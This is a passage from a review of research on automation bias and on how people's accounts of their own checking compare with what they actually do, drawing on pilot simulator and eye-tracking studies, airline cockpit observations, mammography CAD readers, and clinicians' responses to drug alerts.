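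Students who estimated that the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them, with a correlation of −.44. In the discussion, Skitka concludes the opposite, that people who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. But the table lists the estimated percentage of failures, so the correlation more naturally suggests that suspicious students checked more, as one would expect.

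### Two people at the controls

In a study published in 2001, Mosier, Skitka, Melisa Dunbar and Lori McDonnell tested whether the second pilot on an airliner would catch what the first one missed. Automation bias persisted in professional crews, and so did the false memories of an engine fire. Neither training about automation bias nor on-screen prompts to verify made a detectable difference to the crews' errors.

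As Skitka notes, the study can't show exactly how much a second pilot helped, because it had no comparable group of pilots flying alone. To measure that, she and her colleagues had 144 students do the simulated flying task, either alone or in one of 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and made all the responses. The other helped watch for events while working through 75 two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The researchers told both students to monitor the system.

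The pairs did no better than the individuals on either kind of error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same result in their journal article on the experiment. On average, students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

If each member of a pair had been as watchful as a student working alone, and their lapses had been independent, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time (0.31 × 0.31), so the pairs' result is worse than it may seem. The co-pilot's multiplication task must account for some of the shortfall, since a co-pilot who is doing sums isn't watching a gauge. People also tend to make less effort when they share a job, which psychologists call social loafing. And the two lapses may not have been independent, because both members had the same aid and could have become less watchful when it gave no warning.

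Training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A third of the students learned about both kinds of error and how to avoid them, and they followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for students with the ordinary instructions. Omission errors may not have fallen because people have to remember the lesson without a prompt when the aid gives no message, while a wrong instruction gives them something to check. Adding the word "Verify" to the aid's messages had no detectable effect.

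Skitka told Aviation Today that the most immediate step available was to point out potential errors during training. The results support this as a way to keep students from following bad advice, but the support is weaker for airline crews, who did not get the same benefit from training in the 2001 study.

### Making people answer for their performance

The researchers also tested whether people check more carefully when they expect to have to justify what they did. Earlier psychological research had found that such accountability could reduce some biases and encourage more complex thinking. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) tested it as a remedy in two groups of people and reported the results in terms of how accountable people felt.

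In the 1998 experiment, the experimenters varied how accountable pilots would be for their performance, but this had no significant effect. In a later analysis of the same data, however, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and their use of the automation double-checked it against other cues more often and made fewer errors.

In this analysis, at least, what pilots reported about themselves agreed with what they did. But the analysis can't show that feeling responsible caused pilots to check their displays, so it doesn't establish that airlines should cultivate that feeling. Pilots who are careful by temperament may both feel more responsible and look at more displays. Having just caught two failures might also make a pilot feel more responsible when answering the questions. The researchers ran this analysis after their planned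 comparison had found nothing, and searches of that kind produce more chance results than planned tests do.

Every pilot shut down the healthy engine, including those who felt most accountable. The advantage of feeling accountable must therefore have come from the failures that the automation didn't announce.

Accountability imposed by an experimenter worked better with students. In an experiment Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, 181 students did the simulated flying task. Those held accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors. This was a planned comparison between groups, unlike the 1998 analysis of felt accountability, so it is better evidence that accountability can change behaviour.

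The obvious explanation for the difference is that airline pilots are already accountable to their employer and passengers, so an experimenter can add little, while students in a laboratory have much less at stake. If so, accountability should help most in jobs where people don't already feel responsible for their errors. But the pilots' experiment was probably too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the pilots and students did different tasks.

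In an Arizona State University thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins cites the 2000 experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance. But Wilkins finds surprisingly little research on how accountability works when people deal with machines instead of each other.

Time pressure may weaken any effect of accountability. In a 2007 study that Mosier describes, pilots had to diagnose a problem in an automated cockpit. They took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more of it when the displays contradicted one another. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. An engine-fire message makes people feel rushed, and a pilot who feels responsible for the aircraft may feel that pressure most strongly.

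None of these experiments tested whether accountability changes how people describe their checking. Someone who expects to justify a decision has a reason to check more, but also to overstate how much they checked. The pilots' false memories came up while they were explaining their decisions, so a stronger demand for explanations might produce more of them. An experimenter could test this by repeating the false-fire flights with only some pilots expecting to defend their decision, then asking all of them what was on the display.

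## Watching airline crews with observers and eye trackers, 1999 to 2026

Airlines have written rules for when pilots must check something and, often, what they must say aloud as they do. Researchers can therefore compare a crew's behaviour with rules the crew already knows, both on ordinary flights and in simulators.

### What the monitoring pilot has to do

On each flight one pilot flies and the other monitors, and they often swap on the next leg. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gathers the official guidance on both roles. The monitoring pilot must follow the aircraft's path, speed and systems, call out anything that departs from the plan, and intervene if necessary. A 2013 US regulation requires any pilot who sits at the controls without flying to carry out the monitoring duties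 in the airline's manual.

Much of this work is now supervising the autopilot, which may hold an altitude, climb at a set speed or follow a programmed path, depending on its mode. Sometimes it changes mode by itself. The flight mode annunciator, a strip at the top of a pilot's main display, shows which mode the autopilot and autothrottle are in. In 2022 the FAA recommended that pilots always check the annunciator after selecting a change, and again after a distraction.

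Airlines disagree about whether pilots should also announce what they read there. An FAA team found in 1996 that some manufacturers and airlines wanted crews to call out every mode change, while others thought this burdensome and possibly distracting. A crew that says nothing after a mode change may therefore be breaking one airline's rules but not another's. According to Sarter, official guidance also tends to describe what monitoring should achieve rather than how to do it. Observers can check whether a pilot made a required callout, but they have no agreed figure for how often the pilot should have looked at a display.

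### Looking at the mode display

In 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published an experiment in which 20 experienced pilots flew for an hour in a full Boeing 747-400 simulator while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The pilots spent 31% of the time looking at the main flight display and 25% looking at the map. They spent 2.5% looking at the mode annunciator, in glances that averaged 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on the same display.

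Over an hour, 2.5% comes to about 90 seconds, or about 225 glances of 0.4 seconds each. The pilots therefore looked at the annunciator often, once every 16 seconds on average. But a glance can reveal a mode change only if it comes after the change. Pilots often failed to check the annunciator after selecting a mode themselves, and often failed to notice when the automation changed modes on its own.

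Three times during the flight, the researchers also made the annunciator show a mode that made no sense at that point, while the aircraft kept behaving normally. Each time, between 10 and 12 of the pilots looked at it. Only one pilot noticed anything wrong, on one of the three occasions.

Another planted problem did affect the flight. When pilots entered a new cruising altitude, the autopilot switched to a mode in which the aircraft would not start its descent unless the pilot took an extra step. Four of the 20 pilots corrected this in time. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that nine of the other 16 looked at the display of the wrong mode and did nothing about it. Many of the pilots who failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why the aircraft had stayed level.

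Some of these pilots may have read the label correctly without knowing what it implied, so the researchers also questioned pilots about how the modes behave. They concluded that gaps in pilots' knowledge were part of the problem. A pilot who read the label without understanding it could truthfully say "I checked the mode", and eye-tracking data would confirm it.

In 2006, Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker published a study of 12 professional pilots who flew from Amsterdam to London in a Boeing 737 simulator. The flying pilot looked at the annunciator after 56% of the 418 mode changes, and the other pilot after 65%. The crews relied little on the annunciator and used various other strategies to follow what the autopilot was doing.

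Sarter writes in a summary of this study that about 40% of the mode changes were never visually verified. That figure is probably the average of the two pilots' individual miss rates (44% and 35%). The share that neither pilot checked would be lower. It can be at most 35% if the monitoring pilot looked after 65% of the changes, and it would be about 15% (0.44 × 0.35) if the two pilots' lapses were independent.

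Across several experiments, Sarter finds that pilots prefer to watch speed, altitude and attitude (whether the nose is up or down and the wings are level), which show what the aircraft is doing. Pilots in a 1999 Airbus A340 simulator study by Huettig and colleagues spent 4.7% of their time looking at the mode annunciator. Watching the aircraft's behaviour is reasonable when a wrong mode soon sends the aircraft the wrong way, but it doesn't help with a problem like the delayed descent, because the aircraft correctly flies level until it should start down.

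How much pilots look at the annunciator also depends on the flight. In a 2015 NASA study by Dill and Young, ten crews dealt with bad weather, equipment failures and unexpected instructions, and at least one pilot was looking at the annunciator about 12% of the time. The monitoring pilot returned to it every 4.1 seconds on average. A figure such as 2.5% therefore describes only one kind of flight.

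### Comparing pilots' accounts with their gaze

Few of these studies compared pilots' own accounts with the eye-tracking record. A small experiment by Diez and colleagues, published in 2001, came close. It put five Boeing 777 pilots in a desktop simulator, interrupted each flight and asked them to recall what the instruments showed. The pilots remembered altitude, speed and position well but did much worse on the autopilot's modes. They could often say that some mode was engaged but not which one. They had tended to look 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer at the readings they recalled correctly.

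This tests memory for a reading, not whether pilots know how often they check. Sarter held three focus groups with 12 aviation professionals, most of them pilots, and asked how pilots actually monitor their instruments. The groups met by video call, so there was no gaze record to compare with the answers. Sarter warns that asking trainees to describe their own scanning is "not very reliable". That fits the rest of the evidence, but Sarter didn't measure the gap between how pilots describe their scanning and how they scan.

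*Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study* (Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues, 2021) tested what instructors believed about other pilots' gaze. Several instructors at a US airline thought that a monitoring pilot would look more at the main flight display when its flight director, a set of marks that show how to steer, was on. When 19 first officers flew approaches in a simulator, they tended to look at the display less with the flight director on. An airline therefore probably can't rely on the impressions of even experienced instructors to judge how well its pilots monitor.

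### Whether the second pilot covers the gaps

Airlines that put two pilots in the cockpit hope that one will notice what the other misses. *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (Jarvis, 2017) tracked the eyes of both pilots in 17 Boeing 737 crews during simulated arrivals at Heathrow, with and without the autopilot. The analysis covered 375 seconds of each flight.

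| Average time looking at | Flying pilot, autopilot off | Flying pilot, autopilot on | Monitoring pilot, autopilot off | Monitoring pilot, autopilot on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude display | 212.8 s | 47.8 s | 58.5 s | 39.8 s |
| Navigation display | 18.0 s | 52.5 s | 36.4 s | 50.5 s |

When the autopilot was on, the flying pilot looked far less at the attitude display and more at the navigation display. The monitoring pilot could have compensated by watching the attitude display more, but made the same shift. With the autopilot on, the two pilots looked at the attitude display for a combined 87.6 seconds, so even if they never looked at it simultaneously, it went unwatched for more than three-quarters of the period.

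UK guidance tells pilots to monitor the instruments with the autopilot on as they would when flying by hand. But the flying pilots spent 57% of their time looking at the attitude display when flying by hand and 13% with the autopilot on. This isn't necessarily careless, since the autopilot was holding the attitude and nothing went wrong on these flights. Jarvis suggests that the guidance may be unrealistic.

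Jarvis also questions accident reports that blame "inadequate" monitoring. Investigators, like the analysts of incident reports in the 1970s, usually have only the outcome as evidence.

It can be useful for both pilots to monitor the same thing. One member of Sarter's focus groups argued that when a crew abandons a landing at 50 feet, both pilots should confirm that the nose is coming up and the power is increasing. In a 2011 experiment by van Dijk and colleagues, the captain's and first officer's airspeed readings slowly drifted apart, and pilots who spent more time looking at the other pilot's display found the fault sooner. Only six crews took part, but the result is consistent with the view that looking usually helps.

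### Sixty ordinary flights

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports observations from 60 scheduled flights at three airlines. Berman, an airline pilot, studied each airline's manual beforehand. He sat in the jump seat, a spare cockpit seat, and tried to record every deviation from the manual, however minor.

He recorded 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight, ranging from 1 to 38. Dismukes and Berman use the word "deviations" because some were sensible. A pilot who makes a callout late because they were answering air traffic control has departed from the manual but may have done the right thing.

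| Type of deviation | Number | Caught and corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 391 | 22 (5.6%) |
| Checklist use | 194 | 28 (14.4%) |
| Flying, navigation, communication and planning | 314 | 111 (35.4%) |
| All | 899 | 161 (17.9%) |

In 67 of the monitoring deviations, a pilot wasn't watching the aircraft, for instance while the autopilot was levelling off. In another 113, a pilot skipped a required verification. On one descent, the first officer set and announced a new altitude, and the captain, distracted by conversation, didn't confirm it on the display. The altitude was correct, so nothing happened. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a riskier case in which a first officer swapped the digits of a heading while the captain was steering onto the runway. The captain didn't check it, and Berman spoke up.

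The other 211 monitoring deviations were late or missing callouts. In 137 of these, the callout was the one the monitoring pilot is supposed to make when the aircraft comes within 1,000 feet of its assigned altitude. A chime sounds at about the same moment, and a pilot who waits for it is relying on the automation instead of monitoring the altitude. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews missed this call about a third of the time. They suspect that complacency plays a part, since the chime is very reliable. But if the crew has set the wrong altitude, the chime may not sound when it should.

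The rule may also be a poor one, because the pilot has only a few seconds to make the call and is often busy. A member of Sarter's focus groups said that one airline had prescribed the exact wording of its altitude call, but its own observers found that "essentially nobody's doing that". Some airlines have since reduced the number of callouts they require.

Dismukes and Berman stress that crews did nearly everything correctly. They put the overall rate of deviations at probably well under 1% of opportunities, since one airline's checklists had 197 items, each of which a pilot could get wrong in several ways. The average of 3.2 checklist deviations per flight is about 1.6% of 197, so the rate falls below 1% only if each item counts as more than one opportunity. A low overall rate can also include frequent failures on particular checks, since crews can perform 99% of their checks and still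 miss one particular call a third of the time.

### Answers without a look

At these airlines, pilots normally set the switches from memory in a fixed order and then use a checklist to confirm the most important ones. One pilot reads out an item, and the other is supposed to look at it and give a standard answer. By answering, the pilot claims that the item is in the right position, so an observer who also sees where the pilot is looking can compare stated with actual monitoring for the same check.

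In 43 cases, Berman saw a pilot answer without an effective look. One first officer asked "Doors?" and the captain answered "Closed" while looking down at a flight bag. An overhead panel showed that the rear cargo door was open, and the first officer caught the mistake. Another captain looked straight at a switch and said it was on when it was off, which may be a real-world case of looking without seeing.

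In the 43 cases, some pilots never looked, some answered before they looked, and some looked and gave the wrong answer. Written procedures are often vague about whether a pilot must look again at a switch or may rely on having set it a minute earlier, so a pilot who answers from memory may be sincere and even within the rules. But after setting the same switch on hundreds of flights, the pilot may be remembering an earlier flight.

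There was less than one such case per flight, among dozens of spoken answers, which suggests that plainly recited checks were uncommon. Other shortcuts were harder to hear. In 48 cases, a pilot skipped all or part of the first pass and used the checklist as a list of things to do. Every answer could then be true, but the crew had checked each item only once when the airline expected two checks. The answer "Set and checked" for the item "hydraulics" covered both the pump switches and the pressure gauges, but some pilots looked only at the switches. Berman and Dismukes suspect that many of them didn't realise they had left anything out.

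In another 17 cases, the monitoring pilot recited the checklist from memory instead of reading the card. Dismukes and Berman explain that reading a familiar list item by item feels slow and laborious, and crews are often in a hurry. They recommend a habit they saw in one pilot, who pointed at each item while answering. Pointing slows the pilot down slightly and draws both pilots' attention to the switch, but Dismukes and Berman did not test whether it reduces errors.

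### How far to trust the counts

Crews caught only 18% of the deviations, but that figure understates how well they monitored because it includes deviations there was little point in correcting, such as a late callout once the altitude chime has sounded. Crews caught 14 of 18 mistakes in using the autopilot's control panel, which could have sent the aircraft the wrong way. In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of deviations had no visible consequence beyond slightly weakening a safeguard.

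The difference between captains and first officers is harder to explain away. When monitoring, captains caught 27.9% of the flying pilot's deviations, while first officers caught 12.1%. Berman couldn't tell whether first officers had missed the captain's deviations or had noticed them and kept quiet.

In earlier simulator studies, pilots who had let an error pass most often said that they had seen it but thought it too minor to mention. The next most common answer was that they hadn't noticed it. Some pilots who said they had seen the error surely had, but that answer is more flattering, and pilots who learn of an error afterwards may come to believe they saw it at the time. Pilots therefore probably noticed fewer errors than they reported.

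Pilots also knew that Berman was watching and presumably took more care than usual, so deviations would be more common without an observer. Captains flew 37 of the 60 flights, and an imbalance that large would arise by chance only about 7% of the time, so some captains may have chosen to fly because they had an observer. Still, pilots knowingly break rules even when observed. In a 1999 study of 314 flights, Klinect, Wilhelm and Helmreich classed 54% of observed errors as intentional noncompliance.

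From his position, Berman also had to judge where pilots were looking by the direction of their heads, so he could have missed a sideways glance or credited a pilot with checking a switch while the pilot was staring past it. He was writing notes during busy periods. He recorded more checklist and procedural deviations in the aircraft he knew best, which suggests that he overlooked some in the others. Each flight had only one observer, so nobody could check his judgements.

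The choice of what to count probably mattered more than any of this. Klinect and colleagues reported 1.84 errors per flight, about an eighth of Berman's figure, and Dismukes and Berman attribute much of the difference to their own effort to include trivial deviations. Such totals are useful for comparing types of check within a study, but they don't measure how careful airline pilots are.

Observers' ratings should be interpreted with similar care. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014), an industry working group reports that crews whom observers rated poor or marginal at monitoring had three times as many mismanaged errors as crews rated good or outstanding. Better monitoring may well help crews manage errors, but an observer who has just watched a crew mishandle an error is also likely to rate that crew's monitoring lower.

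### Eyes on the instruments, thoughts elsewhere

Observers and eye trackers cannot record what a pilot is thinking. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner of NASA and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler examined what pilots think about while using cockpit automation. Automation is partly meant to give pilots time to plan the next stage of the flight, but Casner and Schooler found that pilots may not spend all of that time thinking about the flight, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *What Were They Thinking*.

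In a second study, published in 2015, Casner and Schooler looked at why pilots miss routine callouts. They found that pilots' minds sometimes wander, perhaps to a holiday or a family matter, while their eyes stay on the instruments. Pilots seemed to have some control over this, holding off such thoughts when they expected a short, important period of monitoring. The evidence for these thoughts comes from pilots' own reports, which no recording can confirm, but pilots have little reason to invent daydreams, so any bias is probably towards reporting too few.

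Mumaw and Billman use this work to argue more broadly that gaze does not prove attention. A pilot may look at a display while working out a complicated radio instruction. Strong expectations can make a pilot miss something in plain view. Mumaw and Billman note that before Spanair flight 5022 crashed, a visual check failed to reveal that the flaps were not set for take-off. A pilot may also see and remember a mode without understanding what it will do, as did some of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend.

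They also argue that pilots can be aware of things they never look at directly. Peripheral vision is good at picking up movement, such as a rapidly changing altitude scale or the other pilot reaching for a control. Pilots also use hearing and touch. A Boeing pilot in Sarter's focus groups described resting a hand on the throttles, which move when the automation adjusts the power, and noticing a change in the flight path almost before the instruments showed it. Some of the mode changes that pilots never looked at in the 2006 study may therefore not have surprised them.

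Mumaw and Billman recommend combining gaze data with other evidence. An experimenter can briefly hide a display and ask what it showed, encourage the crew to talk about what they notice, or test whether they know what a mode does. Mumaw and Billman think the best evidence is usually the pilot taking the right action, because that normally requires seeing and understanding the problem. But on most flights the right response to most readings is to do nothing, so an experimenter usually has to introduce an error.

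Zaal and colleagues had the captain secretly work with them and make deliberate mistakes, such as asking for more flap while the aircraft was still too fast. Each first officer faced 15 problems of various kinds across four scenarios, and the researchers analysed where the first officers looked during four of those problems. First officers who dealt with a problem successfully tended to look more at the display with the relevant information, and changed where they looked from one problem to the next. Zaal and colleagues therefore question how far airlines can train pilots to follow a fixed pattern of looking.

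### Training and rules up to 2026

The Flight Safety Foundation's working group made 20 recommendations in 2014. It advised airlines to define each pilot's monitoring duties, teach pilots why their attention lapses, and assess monitoring during training and routine checks. It also advised them to look for monitoring procedures that their check pilots were unwilling or unable to enforce, and to consider turning these into more flexible policies. The group argued that a rule everyone ignores encourages pilots to ignore other rules.

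Airlines were slow to change their training. In Sarter's 2021 focus groups, participants said most airlines did not routinely train pilots in how to scan their instruments and often assumed new recruits already knew. One said that airlines with little money teach only what the regulator requires. In its 2022 guidance, the FAA asks for much more, including training in how monitoring breaks down under heavy workload. But in 2024, Sarter still found significant gaps in knowledge about effective scanning and how to teach it.

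Part of the problem is that instructors sit behind their trainees and can't see where they are looking. Qantas was the first airline to build an eye tracker into a full flight simulator, and Air France, Emirates and Singapore Airlines have worked on similar systems. As of Sarter's report, none of these had become a regular part of training. *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* (Dolan, January 2026) reported that researchers could accurately tell the flying pilot from the monitoring pilot by gaze alone. That could help an instructor spot a pilot who has drifted out of the monitoring role, but it doesn't show that a pilot whose gaze fits the role will catch an error.

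*Improving Airline Pilots' Visual Scanning and Manual Flight Performance* (Lefrancois and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence that gaze training can work. Seven airline pilots received feedback on their own eye movements and saw examples from highly accurate pilots. They then monitored and flew a manual approach better than seven pilots without this training. The groups were very small, and because the pilots were flying by hand, the result may not apply to supervising an autopilot.

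This kind of feedback might still work where warnings have failed. Pilots feel the aircraft respond when they handle the controls badly, but Dismukes and Berman point out that skipping a check usually has no visible effect, because the item was already in the right position. Pilots' checking habits can therefore decay for years without their noticing. A recording of their gaze would show them which items they never looked at, but not which ones they looked at without taking anything in.

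## Clinicians' reported and observed checks before generative AI, 1999 to 2021

Airlines need an observer or an eye tracker to find out what a pilot checked, but charts, bills and prescriptions record much of a doctor's work. Medical researchers can therefore compare what doctors say they do with records kept for other purposes.

Adams, Soumerai and colleagues (1999), in *Evidence of self-report bias in assessing adherence to guidelines*, collected studies that compared clinicians' own reports of their practice with another measure of it. Of 326 studies of whether clinicians follow official guidelines, published between 1980 and mid-1996, only 20 included both, and only ten of those gave figures that could be compared. Researchers were relying more and more on self-reports, which were the only measure in 41% of guideline studies by 1995.

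The ten studies contained 37 comparisons between how often clinicians said they followed a recommendation and how often they did according to an objective source. In 32 comparisons (87%), the clinicians' own figure was higher. The median overestimate was 27 percentage points, equivalent to saying you screen 80% of eligible patients when you screen 53%.

The ten studies covered matters such as cancer screening, caesarean sections and drugs for heart attacks, and none concerned automation. They are useful as a baseline because they show that people overstate how well they follow rules even when no machine is involved. If a survey of people who use an automated aid showed a similar gap, the aid might not have caused any of it.

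Adams and colleagues suspect that clinicians mostly gave the answer they thought they ought to give. Two of the five exceptions fit this idea, because they came from general practitioners in Pakistan who apparently didn't know the guidelines and so had no approved answer to give. Two comparisons are weak evidence, though. Memory could also contribute. People tend to remember events as more recent than they were, so a doctor who last examined a patient two years ago may count that examination as this year's.

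Poor records could also explain some of the gap, because a doctor may examine a patient's breasts and not write it down. But they can't explain all of it, because in two of the studies actors posed as patients or customers and noted what the clinician did. In one of these studies, pharmacists overstated their adherence on all four practices the researchers compared. The results of the other, on preventing sexually transmitted diseases, were more mixed and included the remaining three exceptions.

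### Mammograms that the computer left unmarked

Computer-aided detection programs mark areas of a mammogram (a breast X-ray) that might be cancer. A reader, usually a radiologist, then decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. In a British trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without one of these programs. The program made no significant difference to how many cancers they caught or how many healthy women they recalled.

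The trial included only about 16 cancers that the program had missed. To learn more about how readers handle such cases, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, assembled a new set of 60 cases. Thirty were cancers, chosen so that the program had missed 20 of them. It had left nine of those unmarked and had marked only the wrong places on the other 11. Twenty readers from the original trial judged the new set with the program's output, without being told that it would perform much worse than before.

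The readers recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% in the trial. The researchers couldn't tell whether the program had misled the readers or the cases were hard, so they had 19 other readers judge the same films without the program.

| Cancers, by what the program did | Recalled by readers with the program | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer (10) | 81% | 90% |
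| Marked only other places (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9) | 21% | 46% |

The drop from 46% to 21% is large, but it is based on nine cancers. Six experienced readers later reviewed all 30 knowing the answers, and the researchers concluded from their comments that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Four of those six were among the nine unmarked cancers. Of the other five unmarked cancers, readers with the program recalled 33% and readers without it recalled 54%.

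The researchers also did not assign readers to the two groups at random. The group that used the program included 12 radiologists and the other only six, although Alberdi and colleagues considered the groups equivalent in experience and qualifications. The group without the program did nine points better even on cancers that the program had marked correctly, where the marks should have helped the other group. It also recalled a larger share of healthy women (14% compared with 10%). Neither difference was statistically significant, but together they suggest that the group without the program may have been readier to recall anyone. If that explains the nine-point gap, it could also explain about nine of the 25 points on unmarked cancers.

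That would still leave a substantial effect, and other experiments support it. *The message matters*, a 2024 paper on how such programs should word their advice, cites several experiments in which people missed more cancers when the program failed to highlight them than when they worked without the program.

The readers may still have acted reasonably. In the original trial, each set of 60 cases had contained one or two unmarked cancers and between six and 11 unmarked healthy cases, so readers had learned that a film without marks was usually normal. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. The readers were applying a sensible rule to cases that the experimenters had chosen to make it fail. The rule would work better still in ordinary screening, where cancer is much rarer than in any test set, though not for the few women whose cancers the program misses.

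Some readers didn't notice that the program had become worse. Ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of those thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, although the proportion had roughly doubled, and five thought its marks were more useful than in the trial. The study measured whether readers' checks worked, but it didn't record where they looked, and the questionnaire answers that Alberdi and colleagues report don't describe how readers searched the films.

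### Watching the readers at work

In a second paper, the same group came closer to observing the checks themselves. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) reports about a month of observations, some during the trial and some in everyday screening. The researchers filmed readers and asked them to think aloud as they worked.

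Readers were told to use the marks only as a cue to look at something, and to decide for themselves whether to recall the woman. The marks sometimes influenced that decision too. One reader said she would probably recall a woman with dense breasts because of a mark, but "without the prompt I'd probably let it go". Others treated the absence of a mark as evidence that a case was normal.

This is a gap between a rule and behaviour, like that of the pilots who shut down a healthy engine. But the readers weren't misdescribing what they did, and the researchers knew about the breach partly because a reader mentioned it aloud when they could easily have kept quiet. The paper doesn't report how often readers broke the rule, and people thinking aloud on film may work more carefully than usual.

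After the trial, some readers told the researchers that the marks had alerted them to signs they would otherwise have missed. The trial data partly support this. Alberdi and colleagues looked at cases in which a reader made different decisions about the same cancer with and without the program. Where the program had marked the cancer correctly, readers were right only with the program 147 times and right only without it 113 times. Where it had missed the cancer, the figures were 73 and 89.

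The benefit was much smaller than it could have been. Without the program, readers made the wrong decision about a cancer 741 times in 2,994, and in 314 of those cases the program had marked the cancer correctly. If readers had acted on every correct mark and missed no others, the miss rate would have fallen from about 25% to 14%. But the program had averaged two marks per case in an earlier evaluation, most of them presumably false. Readers often dismissed the correct marks along with the rest.

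Readers also complained that the program missed obvious features and made too many false marks, which were distracting. The paper's list of their complaints doesn't include the reassuring effect of an unmarked film, although the researchers found that effect the most worrying. Perhaps people notice a machine's false alarms more easily than they notice that the absence of an alarm has changed their mind.

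The researchers found no evidence that readers had paid less attention to unmarked X-rays, and thought it plausible that readers had seen the abnormality and then persuaded themselves to dismiss it. Their methods were not well suited to distinguishing these explanations, because neither video of readers at work nor counts of their decisions can show how carefully someone examined an X-ray.

### Opening the drug reference

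*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, 2019) measured checking more directly. In the study, 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribed drugs for fictional patients on a simulated hospital system. Each list of drugs included one that was dangerous for that patient. Students could open a reference entry for any drug with a click, and the system logged which entries they opened and for how long.

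Every student worked through two cases with no alerts, two with correct alerts and two with faulty alerts. In the cases with faulty alerts, the software gave no warning about the dangerous drug and a false warning about a safe one. Lyell told the students that the software could be wrong, showed them how to check it against the reference, and told them to believe the reference if the two disagreed.

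| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the entry for the dangerous drug | 47.1% | 44.2% | 15.4% |
| Prescribed the dangerous drug | 47.1% | 8.3% | 77.1% |
| Prescribed it after opening the entry | 35.4% | 7.5% | 45.9% |
| Prescribed it without opening the entry | 57.5% | 9.0% | 82.8% |

Students who received faulty alerts still used the drug reference. When a false warning flagged a safe drug, they opened that drug's entry 49% of the time, about as often as students with no alerts opened the entry for the dangerous drug. They checked the drugs the software flagged and mostly didn't check the others. A manager who counted only how many entries they opened might not have noticed much wrong.

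Fewer look-ups explain only part of the increase in errors. With no alerts, students who did not look the drug up avoided it 42.5% of the time, presumably because many of them recognised the danger from memory. With faulty alerts, they avoided it only 17.2% of the time. Some fall is expected because this group now included students who would otherwise have looked the drug up. But even if none of those students had spotted the danger unaided, and the others had been as alert as before, the figure would have fallen only to about 27%. Software that failed to flag the drug seems to have made students less likely to think about it, as well as less likely to look it up.

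Nearly half of the students who opened the entry for the dangerous drug while using faulty software prescribed it anyway. Lyell compares this to the looking without seeing that Manzey and colleagues found in their life-support simulation, but it accounted for a smaller share of the errors here. Most of the students who accepted the first wrong diagnosis in that simulation had opened every reading they needed, whereas only 17 of the medical students' 185 prescriptions for a dangerous drug under faulty software came after the student had opened its entry.

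False warnings misled students in much the same way. They withheld the safe drug 65% of the time, and 46% of the time even when they had opened the entry that contradicted the warning. Some may have thought it safer to leave out a suspect drug, which is often sensible with a real patient but went against the instruction to trust the reference.

Because every student worked under all three conditions, we can be fairly sure that the faulty alerts caused the fall in look-ups. The number of errors a look-up prevents is harder to estimate, because students chose which entries to open, and a careful student will both open more entries and read them better. Students who avoided errors spent slightly more of their time on the reference (28.4%, compared with 24.7% for those who prescribed a dangerous drug), but they may have avoided errors either because they checked more or because they were more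 careful in general.

Practising doctors know more about drugs than students do, but they have less time and more interruptions, so their figures could be better or worse. The study also has no data on what students would have said about their checking. Eleven of the 120 never opened an entry in any case, and we don't know how many of them would have said they had checked.

### Promises made to get past an alert

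The drug-warning study by Slight and colleagues, described in the first section, covered primary-care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. When clinicians overrode a warning with the reason "will monitor as recommended", they ordered the monitoring in only 35.5% of cases.

Between 2009 and 2011, clinicians at these practices overrode 60% of the alerts they were allowed to override. The hospitals had already removed many of the less useful alerts, so clinicians were not just dismissing useless ones. The researchers randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so clinicians who override less may keep more of their promises.

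Clinicians chose "will monitor" for 218 of the 496 overrides in the sample. A physician and a pharmacist judged 97 of these inappropriate, mostly because the combination was too dangerous to prescribe at all, and the researchers did not look for monitoring in those. The 35.5% therefore applies to the other 121 overrides, for which monitoring was a reasonable plan.

Other reasons held up better. Of 35 entries in which clinicians said they would adjust the dose, 21 (60%) were followed by an adjustment. "Patient has already tolerated combination" is a claim about the past, so it can be false when the clinician makes it. In the paper's detailed results, 63 of these 78 claims met the researchers' test, which was whether the patient had been on the newer drug long enough, and the other 15 were doubtful. The abstract could give the impression that all 78 lacked support.

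The form probably encouraged some of the empty promises. It offered four specific reasons and "other", and none of the four was "I don't think this risk matters for this patient". A doctor who thought so had to choose "other" and type an explanation, or pick something untrue. Many chose "other" and typed nothing. The researchers read the charts for 80 of these blank entries and found a possible good reason in 70, so the records sometimes made clinicians look less thoughtful than they were.

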